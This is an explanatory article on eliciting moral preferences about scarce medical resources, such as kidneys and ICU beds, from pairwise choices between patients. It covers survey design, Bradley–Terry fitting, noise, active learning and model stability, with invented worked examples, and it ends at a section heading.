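# Learning human moral judgments about resource allocation from pairwise choices

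## What it means to learn a moral judgment from choices between two patients

Moral preference elicitation is a family of methods in which researchers ask people about hypothetical moral cases and fit a statistical model to their answers. Much of this work concerns scarce medical resources, especially donated kidneys, because far fewer kidneys are donated than patients need. In a typical study, a participant reads short descriptions of two patients and chooses which one should get the only available kidney. After a few dozen such choices, researchers can fit a model that predicts the participant's next one. The model may predict well because it has captured a principle the person holds, or because it has fitted chance variation in their answers during one session.

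In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose which of two patients should receive a transplant. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent, has waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependents, has waited 3 years, could work 40 hours a week and is obese. Participants who consider only years of life will choose B, while those who are moved by the elderly dependent or the longer wait will lean towards A.

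A simple model of one person's answers to such questions contains a single number for each line of the description. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Feature | Weight per unit | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | +0.10 | 10 years: 1.00 | 20 years: 2.00 |
| Elderly dependents | +0.80 | 1: 0.80 | 0: 0.00 |
| Years waiting | +0.15 | 5 years: 0.75 | 3 years: 0.45 |
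| Weekly work hours | 0.00 | 20 hours: 0.00 | 40 hours: 0.00 |
| Obesity level (steps above underweight) | −0.10 | 0 steps: 0.00 | 3 steps: −0.30 |
| **Score** | | **2.55** | **2.15** |

Patient A scores 0.40 higher. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula for such data, converts that difference into a chance of about 60% that this person picks A. The weights also imply trade-offs that the participant never stated. At 0.80 for a dependent and 0.10 for a year of life, one dependent elderly relative counts as much as eight years of the patient's own life. The participant might accept that trade-off or be appalled on seeing it.

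### The terms

A *pairwise comparison* is a question about which of two described cases should get the resource. Each described property, such as years waiting, is a *feature*, and a case's full set of feature values is its *profile*. The model gives each profile a number called a *score*, which researchers often call a utility. A feature's *weight* is how much one unit of it adds to the score. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) formally sets out the simplest version, in which a function *u* gives every profile a score and the person chooses profile *x* over profile *x′* exactly when *u(x)* is greater than *u(x′)*.

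A real participant asked about the same two patients on two days may pick A once and B once. *Response noise* is the variation in a person's answers that the fitted model treats as chance. The fit does not identify the cause. The participant may have misread a line, found the patients nearly equal, or come to think differently about dependents overnight. In their simulations, Keswani and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for variability that grows as the two patients' scores approach each other. They call variability in the person's underlying weights *preference noise*. Answers from one sitting are often consistent with either kind of noise.

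To check a model, researchers fit its weights to some of a person's answers and measure the share of the remaining answers it predicts correctly, called its *held-out accuracy*. If a participant answers 60 comparisons and researchers fit the model to 50 of them, correctly predicting 9 of the other 10 gives a held-out accuracy of 90%. Guessing would give about 50%. Researchers hold answers out because a flexible enough model can reproduce every answer used to fit it, including the person's mistakes.

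### Why anyone wants such a model

Software already makes part of some allocation decisions, and it needs numbers to do so. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons why computers end up making moral choices. There may be no time to ask a human, as when a driverless car is about to crash. Each decision may be too small to ask a human about, even though the decisions matter together, as with online advertisements. Or the choice may be part of a calculation that no human could do.

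In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor enter a pool to trade donors with one another, and a program searches for the set of trades that gives the most transplants. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The type A patient can trade with either of the others but not with both. Each solution gives two transplants, so a program that only counts transplants treats them as equal, and details of the code determine which one it picks. In many working exchanges, a committee sets weights for choosing between patients, often ad hoc. Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating the weights from pairwise comparisons and using them only to break ties, so that the program never gives up a transplant to favour a particular patient. They ran their surveys on an online work platform and called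 the result a proof of concept. They wrote that doctors, policy-makers and exchange participants would have to take part in setting such weights before anyone used them on real patients.

Pairwise comparisons are also used to consult people about policy. In early 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which designs allocation policy in the United States, invited people to compare priorities for kidney patients two at a time, such as a patient who can no longer have dialysis and one who has waited 10 to 15 years. Participants rated how much more important one was on a scale from 1 to 9. The answers were meant to inform the weights in a planned composite score. Each weight determines how much an attribute affects a patient's total, according to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization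 Exercise*, counted 431 participants, of whom about two thirds were transplant hospital professionals and 1% came from the general public and other groups. Larkin told the committees not to read the exercise as an opinion survey. Participants also compared single attributes rather than the full patient profiles used in the kidney studies. The network paused the kidney project in July 2025, according to OPTN (2025). HRSA, in *A Year in Review*, attributed the pause to a separate problem, organs that went to patients outside the official order.

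Psychologists also use these models to explain which factors affect people's moral judgments and how those factors combine. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with work in artificial intelligence, where the model has to predict a person's judgments and perhaps stand in for them. A psychologist learns little from an accurate prediction if the model's inner workings are unrelated to the person's thinking, but an engineer may not mind.

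### Where the method comes from

Psychologists were fitting scores to paired comparisons long before anyone applied the method to patients. In 1927, Louis Thurstone proposed that each of two options makes a noisy impression on a person, who chooses the one with the stronger impression. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published what is now called the Bradley-Terry model. Economists built choice experiments on a similar idea. A health economist might show respondents two treatments that differ in risk and benefit, then infer from their choices how much risk they would accept for a given benefit. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) places the newer moral surveys in this tradition, which also includes work in marketing, transport research and political science.

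Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted the method in the 2010s. The best-known case is the Moral Machine, in which Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. Other groups then trained models on those answers. Freedman and colleagues ran their kidney surveys in 2016 and 2017. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues asked the people involved in a food-donation service how its algorithm should trade equity against efficiency. When the same questions arose in the triage of Covid-19 patients, Johnston and colleagues had participants compare whole allocation policies, as Keswani and colleagues recount. Flanigan and Si note that pairwise comparisons are also a dominant way of learning the preferences used to align language models.

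Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that asking people to choose between two patients confuses means with ends. They propose that people should say what they want an allocation system to achieve over the long run, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or better survival after surgery, and that an optimisation program should work out which patients to favour. This objection is persuasive if people care about patients' features only because they affect such outcomes, but less so if people think a patient's own conduct should count. That is a view about who deserves the kidney, which is awkward to express as a goal for overall outcomes.

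### Scores and utilitarianism

Utility scores only rank patient profiles, and any feature can contribute to them. Despite their name, they don't presuppose utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In one of their two studies, Boerstler and colleagues described patients partly by the number of serious crimes they had committed. A person who marks patients down for past crimes will get a model with a negative weight on that feature, even if the crimes have no bearing on how much good the kidney would do. Likewise, a positive weight on waiting time can express the view that patients who have waited longer should go first.

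Some reasons for favoring a patient are easier to express as utility than others. Keswani and colleagues count future benefit, urgency, the number of people affected and the expectation that a patient will look after the new organ among the easier ones. Blame for past conduct and concern for fairness are harder to express this way, and philosophers disagree about whether they can be restated as concern for consequences. A model can be fitted without settling that dispute, but it does not show which kind of reason a participant had. Two participants may have identical models that give heavy drinking a weight of −0.3, even though one expects drinkers to damage the new kidney and the other blames them for damaging the old one. They would disagree about a patient who gave up drinking for good ten years ago, but their answers cannot show this if the survey has no feature for it.

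A score rates each patient's profile on its own, so it cannot express a requirement about the decisions as a whole, such as giving every group its share of kidneys.

### Three standards for a fitted model

Most studies report *prediction*, a standard that a model meets when it correctly forecasts choices it was not fitted to. Keswani and colleagues (2024) note that an accurate model might either recover the person's actual scoring function or merely mimic their decisions across many comparisons. Accuracy on held-out choices measures how well the model mimics those decisions. That may be enough for a program that only has to guess a person's answers to more questions of the same kind.

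A further requirement is *stability*, which means that a model fitted to the same person's answers next week should make the same predictions. Boerstler and colleagues give the example of a doctor who says one day that a district should spread medical resources equally across hospitals, and the next day that it should treat as many patients as possible, although nothing relevant has changed. Nobody could tell from these answers which policy the doctor prefers. They add that instability matters more when the stakes are high. Wavering between a candy bar and a piece of fruit does no harm, but somebody's mood should not decide which patient gets a kidney. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so an unstable model is not always faulty. But the earlier model is then out of date, and whoever uses it needs to know.

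The most demanding standard, *endorsed reasons*, requires the model's features and weights to correspond to considerations that the person would endorse on reflection. Keswani and colleagues distinguish agreement in judgment, where the model and the person pick the same patient, from agreement in the process used to reach that judgment. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who cares only about whether a patient has any dependents, so that three count for no more than one. A model with a fixed weight per dependent misdescribes that person, even when it predicts most of their choices correctly.

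A model can copy how someone decides without matching the reasons they endorse. A tired participant might count the features in favour of each patient and choose the patient with more. A model that counted the same way would reproduce how he decided, but he might well object if a hospital adopted it. A patient who goes without a kidney can fairly ask why, and saying that the formula fitted most people's answers is a poor reply.

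A model can predict a person's choices accurately and still misrepresent the principle behind them, as an invented case shows. Suppose that a respondent, Ruth, believes a kidney should go to whoever will gain the most years of life from it, and that age as such should not count. A survey describes patients by their age and their expected gain, and Ruth answers 40 comparisons. In 38 of them the younger patient also gains more years, so favouring youth and favouring years gained lead to the same choice. In the other two the older patient gains more, but Ruth is in a hurry, misreads both, and picks the younger patient each time. The model that best reproduces her 40 answers therefore puts nearly all its weight on age. The researcher then tests it on 20 further comparisons. The younger patient gains more years in 19 of them, and the older patient does in the other. Ruth follows her principle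 in all 20, so the model predicts 19 correctly, a held-out accuracy of 95%.

On Thursday Ruth goes through the original 40 cases again, more carefully, and chooses the older patient in the two odd ones. Her principle and 38 of her 40 answers are the same as on Monday, but the model fitted to the new answers puts the weight on years gained instead of age. The two models disagree about a 62-year-old who would gain 15 years and a 45-year-old, ill in other ways, who would gain 8. Monday's model favours the 45-year-old and Thursday's favours the 62-year-old. Monday's model passed its test, but its weights came from two mistakes, and the only reason anyone could infer from it, that the patient is younger, is one Ruth rejects.

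Repeating the survey will not always reveal a model like that. If the younger patient had gained more years in all 40 comparisons, Ruth would have followed her principle to the same answers on both days, and the same fitting procedure would have given the same weights. It might well have split the weight between age and years gained, since her answers could not separate their effects. The model would then be accurate and perfectly stable, but it would still give patients lower priority for being older.

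## Choosing the features and the pairs to show

Ruth's model was misleading because her questionnaire could barely separate the effect of youth from the effect of years gained. Before anyone answers a survey, researchers determine which effects it can separate by choosing which features to describe, which values each feature can take, and which patients to compare.

### Which features

Researchers can pick the features themselves, but then the survey can only recover principles that they had already thought of. Freedman and colleagues asked the public first. They had 100 online participants read about the kidney waiting list and imagine a country writing a new policy for it. Each participant listed four attributes that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and set aside whatever the American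 allocation algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility. These categories remained:

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that depends on behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, such as cancer prognosis | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future, including life expectancy after surgery | 8 | 1 |
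| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude to the surgery and recovery | 6 | 0 |

Because mentions fell so sharply after the third category, the researchers took only age and the two health categories into their pairwise survey.

The counts measure what came to mind, which may differ from what people would accept. Freedman and colleagues point out that 30 participants might have said yes if asked directly whether a criminal record should count. They also admit that their instructions gave age as an example of an attribute, which probably raised its count, so we can't tell how many of the 80 would have thought of it unprompted. They had picked age because people often named it in informal trials and because existing policy used it to some extent.

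Age gets much less support in surveys that give people a whole list of criteria. In *How should ICU beds be allocated during a crisis?*, Dieteren, van Hulsen and colleagues (2022) asked 1,019 Dutch adults in March 2020 to rate 18 possible criteria for allocating intensive-care beds on a five-point scale. Respondents preferred that personal characteristics, including age, play no role. In *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, Elalouf, Pliskin and Kogut (2020) reported a telephone survey of 604 Jewish Israelis about kidney allocation, in which 24% picked age as the least important criterion. The example in the instructions may not explain the whole gap, because both surveys were done in other countries and the Dutch one was about a different resource. Still, 80 mentions out of 100 is weak evidence that age is most people's leading criterion.

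Rating a list also has a defect, because respondents can endorse criteria that conflict. The Dutch respondents wanted priority for the most vulnerable patients and also for those with the best prospect of full recovery. These will often be different people, and only a choice between two such patients shows which criterion matters more. Elalouf and colleagues asked respondents both to judge the criteria and to choose between patients. About 44% named a patient's status as a registered organ donor as the least important criterion. Yet when the choice was between a 40-year-old registered donor and a 20-year-old who had not signed a donor card, 36% chose the older patient and 20% the younger, while 41% had no preference. A researcher who had used the ranking to select features would have dropped one that seems to affect people's choices. Listening to people while they decide may be a better way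 to find features. Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog (2026) did this in *Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients*, using think-aloud interviews about scarce surgery in the Netherlands.

Each category also has to be presented as a specific description. Freedman and colleagues described behavioural health as either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, both before diagnosis, and general health as either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Participants penalized patients more for heavy drinking than for the cancer. The researchers warn that this might not hold if the drink were soda or the cancer were not in remission. The weight applies to the description that participants read, so it would be a mistake to report it as the weight of "behaviour".

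Boerstler and colleagues studied the same decision but chose quite different features. In their first study, they described patients by decades of life gained, child dependents, drinks per day and serious crimes. Only the drinks overlap with the survey by Freedman and colleagues. The second study by Boerstler and colleagues shares no features with that survey, and neither of their studies includes age.

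### What happens when a feature is missing

Participants may still think about a feature that the survey leaves out. Suppose that a participant's own score for a patient is 0.05 for each year of life gained, minus 0.02 for each year of age, and that the survey shows only the years gained. She assumes that a patient who would gain one more year is probably one year younger. Each extra year on the screen therefore raises her score by 0.05 + 0.02, and the fitted model gives years gained a weight of 0.07. In general, the fitted weight is

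*weight of the shown feature + (weight of the missing feature × the change in the missing feature that she assumes for each unit of the shown one).*

The model will predict her survey answers well, but it goes wrong when somebody applies it to patients whose ages are known. Suppose a 60-year-old would gain 15 years and a 40-year-old would gain 12. Her own weights give them scores of −0.45 and −0.20, so she prefers the younger patient. The model gives them scores of 1.05 and 0.84, so it ranks the older one higher.

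Participants in real surveys may infer features that they aren't shown. Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025), in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, described Covid-19 patients only by their chance of survival and their life expectancy, and allowed for the possibility that participants would infer a patient's age from life expectancy. If participants instead imagine ages at random, the missing feature causes less systematic error and their answers look noisier. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who used information that the model lacked and found that accuracy fell as the share of missing features rose.

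Participants skim long descriptions, so showing every feature does not solve the problem. Health economists sometimes use *partial-profile designs*, in which the two options in each question differ in only some of their features. *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (2026) is about such designs. Its example is a survey about which treatments a government should reimburse, with features such as whether the treatment prevents or cures, its chance of success (33%, 66% or 100%) and how often adverse effects occur.

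### Which values and which pairs

Three features with two values each give eight possible patients and 28 pairs of patients. Freedman and colleagues asked each of 289 participants about all 28 pairs, rather than a random sample of them, and collected 8,092 answers.

But most of those pairs were easy. In 19 of the 28, one patient is at least as good as the other on all three features, assuming that participants favour youth, light drinking and no history of cancer. The patient with all three advantages won 94.0% of comparisons and the patient with none won 6.4%. We learn little from such pairs because the answer is the same whatever the sizes of the weights. If patient A would gain an extra decade and also has an extra child, anyone who gives both features a positive weight chooses A. But if patient B has the extra child instead, choosing A implies that a decade counts for more than a child.

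Only nine of the 28 pairs force a trade-off like that, and three of those repeat an earlier one with a different value for the feature both people share. For example, participants compared a heavy drinker with a cancer survivor when both were 30, and again when both were 70. A simple weighted score has to give the same answer both times, so these repeats can show when a person blames young drinkers more than old ones.

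If the survey uses only two ages, 30 and 70, we cannot tell whether the step from 30 to 50 matters as much as the step from 50 to 70. But adding values greatly increases the number of pairs. In the first study by Boerstler and colleagues, four features with three values each made 81 possible patients. That gives 6,561 ordered pairs, or 3,240 pairs of different patients if we ignore which one is on the left. The second study had five features with between four and six values each, which makes 2,880 patients and more than four million pairs. Nobody can answer all of those, so the researchers chose most of the pairs they showed at random, 52 of the 60 in each session of the first study and 46 of 60 in the second.

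Random draws protect against Ruth's problem because the computer picks each value separately, so two features rise and fall together only by chance. But they also waste some questions on pairs where one patient is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. If participants agree on which direction is better for each feature, about 37% of random pairs in the first study would be like this. About 62%, or roughly 32 of the 52, would be trade-offs.

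Drawing each feature separately can also produce implausible patients, such as someone who is very morbidly obese and expected to work 50 hours a week. One alternative is to start from real cases, as in *Healthcare resource allocation for rare diseases*, a Swiss survey with 157 scenarios based on the attributes of actual diseases. But the features of real cases are often correlated. Younger patients usually gain more years from a kidney, for example, and a survey that kept this correlation would again make it hard to tell whether respondents cared about age or years gained. When the goal is to learn a principle, including a few implausible patients seems better than keeping such correlations.

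How much a feature seems to matter depends on how far apart its values are, so the importance of age can only be stated for a particular age gap. When Elalouf and colleagues asked respondents to choose between a 30-year-old and a 45-year-old with similar prognoses, 71.5% had no preference, 20% chose the younger patient and 5% chose the older. They acknowledge that a wider gap might have produced a stronger preference for the younger patient. The kidney survey used a gap of 40 years, but it doesn't test this cleanly because its participants came from a different sample and had to choose one of the patients.

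Participants may also disagree about how good or bad a feature's value is. *Is There a General Preference for the Worse Off?* reports a choice experiment on whether the public wants to favour people in the worst health. According to its summary, earlier researchers wrongly assumed that everyone values health states in the same way. A person who seems to favour the worse-off patient may think that patient's condition is less bad than the researcher does. In this experiment, each participant first rated the health states, and the researchers used those individual ratings in the choices.

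Most choice experiments in health economics are designed to estimate the preferences of a population, which affects how they assign pairs to respondents. In *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, Street, Street and Flynn (2021) asked 306 Australians to imagine being on a panel allocating the final intensive-care bed. They described patients by age, occupation, caring duties, earlier health and prognosis. Each respondent answered 14 pairs from one of seven prepared sets, so the whole sample covered many more pairs than any one person saw. This design estimates average weights efficiently but works poorly for learning one respondent's views, because 14 answers have to determine the weights of five features.

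### Order and attention checks

The position of a patient or a feature on the screen can also affect answers. Freedman and colleagues shuffled the order of the questions and swapped the positions of the two patients for half of the participants. Boerstler and colleagues also shuffled the features from top to bottom in every question, keeping the same order for both patients. If a participant pays most attention to the top line, each feature then gets that extra attention about equally often. This turns a bias towards one feature into response noise, which is a smaller problem but remains in the data.

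Boerstler and colleagues included two questions per session in which the transplant would shorten one patient's life, to catch participants who were not reading. They threw out all answers from any session in which the participant failed one of these checks. In their second study, they added a window that named the chosen patient and let the participant go back. Participants went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated questions, so slips that people notice at once probably account for little of the noise.

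Heydari and colleagues used a gentler check, showing pairs in which the patients were equal on one feature and one patient was better on the other. In these pairs, 2% of laypeople and 3% of clinicians chose the worse patient at least once. The researchers note that these participants may have been inattentive or may have thought the feature irrelevant. Someone who believes that life expectancy should not count has no reason to prefer either patient when they differ only in life expectancy, and may pick the worse one by chance. Excluding people who fail the check could therefore remove a moral view from the data as well as careless answers. Here, so few people failed that excluding them did not change which results were statistically significant.

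### How the question is put

People can favour different patients depending on who else is on the list. Heydari and colleagues asked clinicians and laypeople who should get the last ventilator. Patient A had a 25% chance of survival with it and a life expectancy of 11 years, and patient B had a 21% chance and 15 years. For some participants they added patient D, with a 16% chance and 13 years, who is worse than B on both counts. Hardly anyone chose D, but the share choosing B rose from 37% to 45% among clinicians and from 38% to 48% among laypeople. Psychologists call this an *attraction effect*, because a clearly inferior option draws people to the option that beats it.

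A model that scores each patient separately cannot reproduce this effect, because adding D does not change the scores of A and B. The effect is also not dependable, since it did not appear when the scarce treatment was the drug remdesivir and every number was one unit higher. Pairwise questions avoid it by never showing a third patient. But hospitals choose from longer lists, and a model fitted to pairs may mispredict how the same person would choose from a list.

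The realism of the scenario can also matter. *Public preferences to trade off gains in total health for health equality* (Comerford, 2023) compared how people chose between the same options in an abstract scenario and in a real case of rationing during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the real case, respondents were less willing to level down, which means making people more equal by leaving some worse off and nobody better off. Some of the apparent support for levelling down seems to come from confusion about the abstract question. A model fitted to the abstract answers would include this confusion in its estimate of how much people care about equality.

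### Fixed or adaptive questions

In all of these surveys the researchers fixed the pairs, or the method for drawing them, before the participant began. The alternative is to let each answer influence the next question, which computer scientists call *active learning*. Keswani and colleagues set out the procedure as a loop:

1. Choose a pair of patients.
2. Record which patient the person picks.
3. Add the pair and the answer to the data.
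4. Refit the model to all the answers so far.
5. Return to step 1 until the planned number of questions is reached.

At step 1, an adaptive survey uses the earlier answers to look for an informative pair, while a random survey ignores them. In their simulations, Keswani and colleagues drew 1,000 candidate pairs in each round and kept the best one according to one of two rules.

The *nearest-boundary rule* picks the pair whose answer the current model predicts with the least certainty. If **w** is the list of fitted weights and **x** and **x′** are the two profiles, this is the pair with the smallest value of |**w** · (**x** − **x′**)|, the absolute difference in scores. The decision boundary is where that difference is zero. The rule is used because many sets of weights fit the answers so far, and a question near the boundary should rule out a large share of them whichever way the person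 answers.

The *disagreement rule* keeps track of many plausible models instead of one, and picks the pair on which they disagree most confidently. Formally, it maximises

*H(y | **x**, S) − E[ H(y | **x**, f) ],*

where **x** now stands for the whole pair, *y* is the coming answer, *S* is the data so far, *f* is one plausible scoring function, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew the person's scoring function.

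Two invented pairs show how the rules differ. For the first pair, every plausible model gives each patient a 50% chance of being chosen. The uncertainty is one bit, and all of it would remain even if we knew the person's scores, so we would learn nothing about the scores from the answer. For the second pair, half of the models give patient A a 95% chance and half give patient B a 95% chance. The uncertainty is again one bit, but only about 0.29 bits would remain if we knew the scores, so we would expect to learn about 0.71 bits from the answer. A single model that averaged the plausible ones would give each patient a 50% chance in both pairs, so the nearest-boundary rule could pick either pair. The rule can therefore use up questions on patients whom the person really finds equal, where the answer is mostly chance.

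### When adaptive questions help

Keswani and colleagues tested both rules on simulated people whose true weights the researchers knew. Each simulated person answered 5 to 50 comparisons of patients with 3 to 15 features. The researchers always fitted a simple weighted score to the answers. They then checked it against the person's true preferences on 1,000 new pairs and averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

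| Simulated person | Adaptive questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Stable weights, no noise | Both rules do better throughout |
| Keeps only the most important of 5 features after 10 questions | Disagreement rule is ahead again within 10 more questions |
| Keeps only the most important of 10 features after 20 or 30 questions | Both rules do the same or worse for the rest of the survey |
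| Switches to unrelated weights, 5 features | Disagreement rule is ahead again within 20 questions |
| Switches to unrelated weights, 10 features | Both rules do the same or worse after the switch |
| Uses if-then rules in place of weights | Same or worse with few features; disagreement rule slightly ahead with many, after 30 questions |
| Lets a few features affect one another's weights | Both rules can be ahead after 30 questions |
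| Response noise | Disagreement rule is ahead even when noise is heavy; nearest-boundary rule only when it is light |
| Preference noise | Both rules do about the same as random at almost every level of noise |

Adaptive questions work poorly when participants change their minds, because the program chooses each question using earlier answers. If a participant stops caring about dependents at question 30, the program chooses the next question using 29 outdated answers. A random survey has the same outdated answers, but they don't affect which questions it asks next. Smaller changes did much less damage. When simulated people narrowed their attention to their four most important features, both adaptive rules recovered and beat random questions.

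For response noise, the researchers added a random amount to the difference between the two patients' scores. Even when this amount had a typical size of 2, and one step on a feature could move a score by at most 1, the disagreement rule did better than random questions after about 20 comparisons. For preference noise, they redrew the person's weights around a central value before every answer. A plausible reason the two kinds of noise had different effects is that a program can overcome response noise by choosing patients who differ more, which widens the gap in scores without increasing the noise. When the weights vary, larger differences between the patients increase the noise as much as the gap.

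So adaptive questions help when the model has roughly the right form and the person's weights stay the same, and they are more robust to violations of these two conditions when there are few features. Kidney surveys with three to five features have few enough, although adaptive questions save little when a survey is small enough to include every pair. But it is doubtful that the two conditions hold. Keswani and colleagues note that many participants in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues seemed to change their weights between sessions. Researchers could discount early answers or allow for more complicated models, but they would need to know beforehand which problem to expect.

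### Adaptive questions with real participants

Simulated people have known weights, so it is easy to tell which method came closest. For real people, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, let the participants judge the results instead.

In one study, participants compared policies for allocating critical-care beds to Covid-19 patients, rather than individual patients. The researchers generated 25 policies that ranked patients by age and days waited, then used British data from April to July 2020 to simulate each policy's outcomes. They described each policy with 16 numbers, including life-years saved, overall survival, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. Simulating the outcomes avoids a weakness of ordinary choice experiments, in which a participant may prefer a combination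 of outcomes that no policy could produce.

Each participant answered 10 adaptive questions and 10 random ones. Half answered the adaptive questions first, and three short puzzles separated the two blocks. The rule for choosing adaptive questions aimed for a good recommendation rather than an accurate set of weights, unlike both rules above. It kept every set of weights consistent with the answers, allowing for some error. It then picked the question that would allow the best guaranteed recommendation, assuming the least helpful answer and the least favourable weights. The researchers worked out the questions in advance for nearly 30,000 possible sequences of answers, so that participants didn't have to wait in either block.

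In the last question, participants compared the policy recommended after the adaptive block with the one recommended after the random block. Of 193 participants, 155 had a preference. Of these, 94 preferred the policy from the adaptive block and 61, about two in five, preferred the one from the random block, a difference unlikely to be chance. The researchers summarise this as 21% more users, which is the 33-person margin divided by the 155.

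This is the best evidence here that adaptive questions can help real people, but it has limits. The participants judged the recommendations within minutes of answering, so the result doesn't show whether they would have agreed a week later. They took 6.5 minutes on average for 21 comparisons and the puzzles, which left less than 19 seconds to compare two policies on 14 visible numbers each. Many probably looked at only a few of the numbers. The program also used the other two of the 16 numbers, which measured inequality between age groups, but didn't show them to participants. A person could also prefer the recommended policy even if the weights behind it were wrong, since there were only 25 policies to choose from.

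More recent work also separates finding a good option from learning all the weights. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, study judgments of how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Comparing 15 options in full takes 105 such judgments. Their program re-ranks the options after each answer and normally compares the current leader with the highest-ranked option it has not yet been compared with. In simulations, the re-ranking helped most when there were many options and few questions. They also developed a rule for when to stop asking, which saved between 11% and 36% of the additional questions allowed when the tolerance for the loss from picking a slightly inferior option was 5%. The simulated people made errors but had fixed priorities, so the simulations did not test what happens when someone's priorities shift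 midway.

Adaptive questions have a further drawback for researchers who want to know what principle a person holds. The program selects pairs that are informative for the model it is fitting, and Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that data collected this way may not generalise well. If the pairs were chosen to fit a linear model and the person turns out to use an if-then rule, the answers may be a poor basis for fitting that rule. The answers also make a poor test set. The nearest-boundary rule selects close calls, on which even a good model will often be wrong, so researchers who use it should set aside some randomly drawn pairs to measure held-out accuracy.

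## Fitting a weighted score to the choices

After collecting the answers, researchers look for the scores that would have made those answers most likely. Freedman et al. and Boerstler et al. both use the Bradley–Terry formula for this. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who used it to rate chess players in 1928, and collects about two dozen ways of deriving it.

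### From odds to scores

One of the shortest derivations, which Good published in 1955, starts from odds. Suppose that participants choose patient A over patient B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at odds of 3 to 1. Good's assumption is that odds multiply, so participants should choose A over C at odds of 6 to 1. The rest is algebra:

1. Write *o(A, B)* for the odds of choosing A over B. The assumption is that *o(A, B) × o(B, C) = o(A, C)* for any three patients.
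2. Pick any patient R as a reference point and define A's score as *s(A) = ln o(A, R)*. R's own score is then 0.
3. The odds of R over B are the inverse of the odds of B over R, so *ln o(A, B) = ln o(A, R) + ln o(R, B) = s(A) − s(B)*.
4. Turning the odds back into a probability gives *P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))*.

Equal scores give each patient a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring patient a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

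Many papers use *p = e^s* in place of the score *s*. The formula then becomes *P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))*. Freedman and colleagues also call *p* a score, but here it is called a patient's *strength* to distinguish it from the weighted score *s*. Multiplying every strength by the same positive number doesn't change the probabilities.

### Three patients and two free numbers

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fit with three patients, *a*, *b* and *c*, and 100 choices between each two of them. The best-fitting strengths are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, and they reproduce the choices closely but not exactly:

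| Pair | Share choosing the first patient | Share under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| *a* or *b* | 63% | 63.7% |
| *a* or *c* | 72% | 71.3% |
| *b* or *c* | 58% | 58.7% |

The model can't fit all three shares exactly because they don't follow the multiplication rule. The odds of *a* over *b* are 63/37, or 1.70, and the odds of *b* over *c* are 58/42, or 1.38. Their product is 2.35, which corresponds to choosing *a* over *c* 70% of the time, but participants did so 72% of the time. One strength serves as the unit, so the model has only two free numbers to match three shares. Lowering the strength of *a* would bring the model's share for *a* over *b* closer to the data but move its share for *a* over *c* further away.

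The fit resolves this by maximising the *likelihood*, the probability the model gives to the whole set of answers. Hamilton and colleagues show that, at the maximum, each patient's expected number of wins equals the actual number. Here *a* won 135 of its 200 comparisons, *b* won 95 and *c* won 70, and the fitted shares give the same totals. Each fitted share differs from the observed one by 0.7 percentage points. With 100 answers per pair, chance alone would typically move a share by about five points, so differences this small are no reason to doubt the multiplication rule.

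But the fit uses only these totals and how often each pair came up. Suppose a participant always picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. Each patient wins half of its comparisons, so the model gives all three the same score and gives each option a 50% chance in every pair. It would give the same scores to someone who chose by tossing a coin. A person's answers can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still look like pure noise in the fit, if their way of choosing doesn't rank the patients.

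In Thurstone's older model, usually called the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the noise in the impression each patient makes is normally distributed. Normal noise makes sense if an impression averages many small stimuli. If the strongest of many stimuli determines the impression instead, the noise has a different distribution, which leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. The choice rarely matters in practice. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar, and in the three-patient example both give the same shares to the nearest percentage point.

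### Scores built from features

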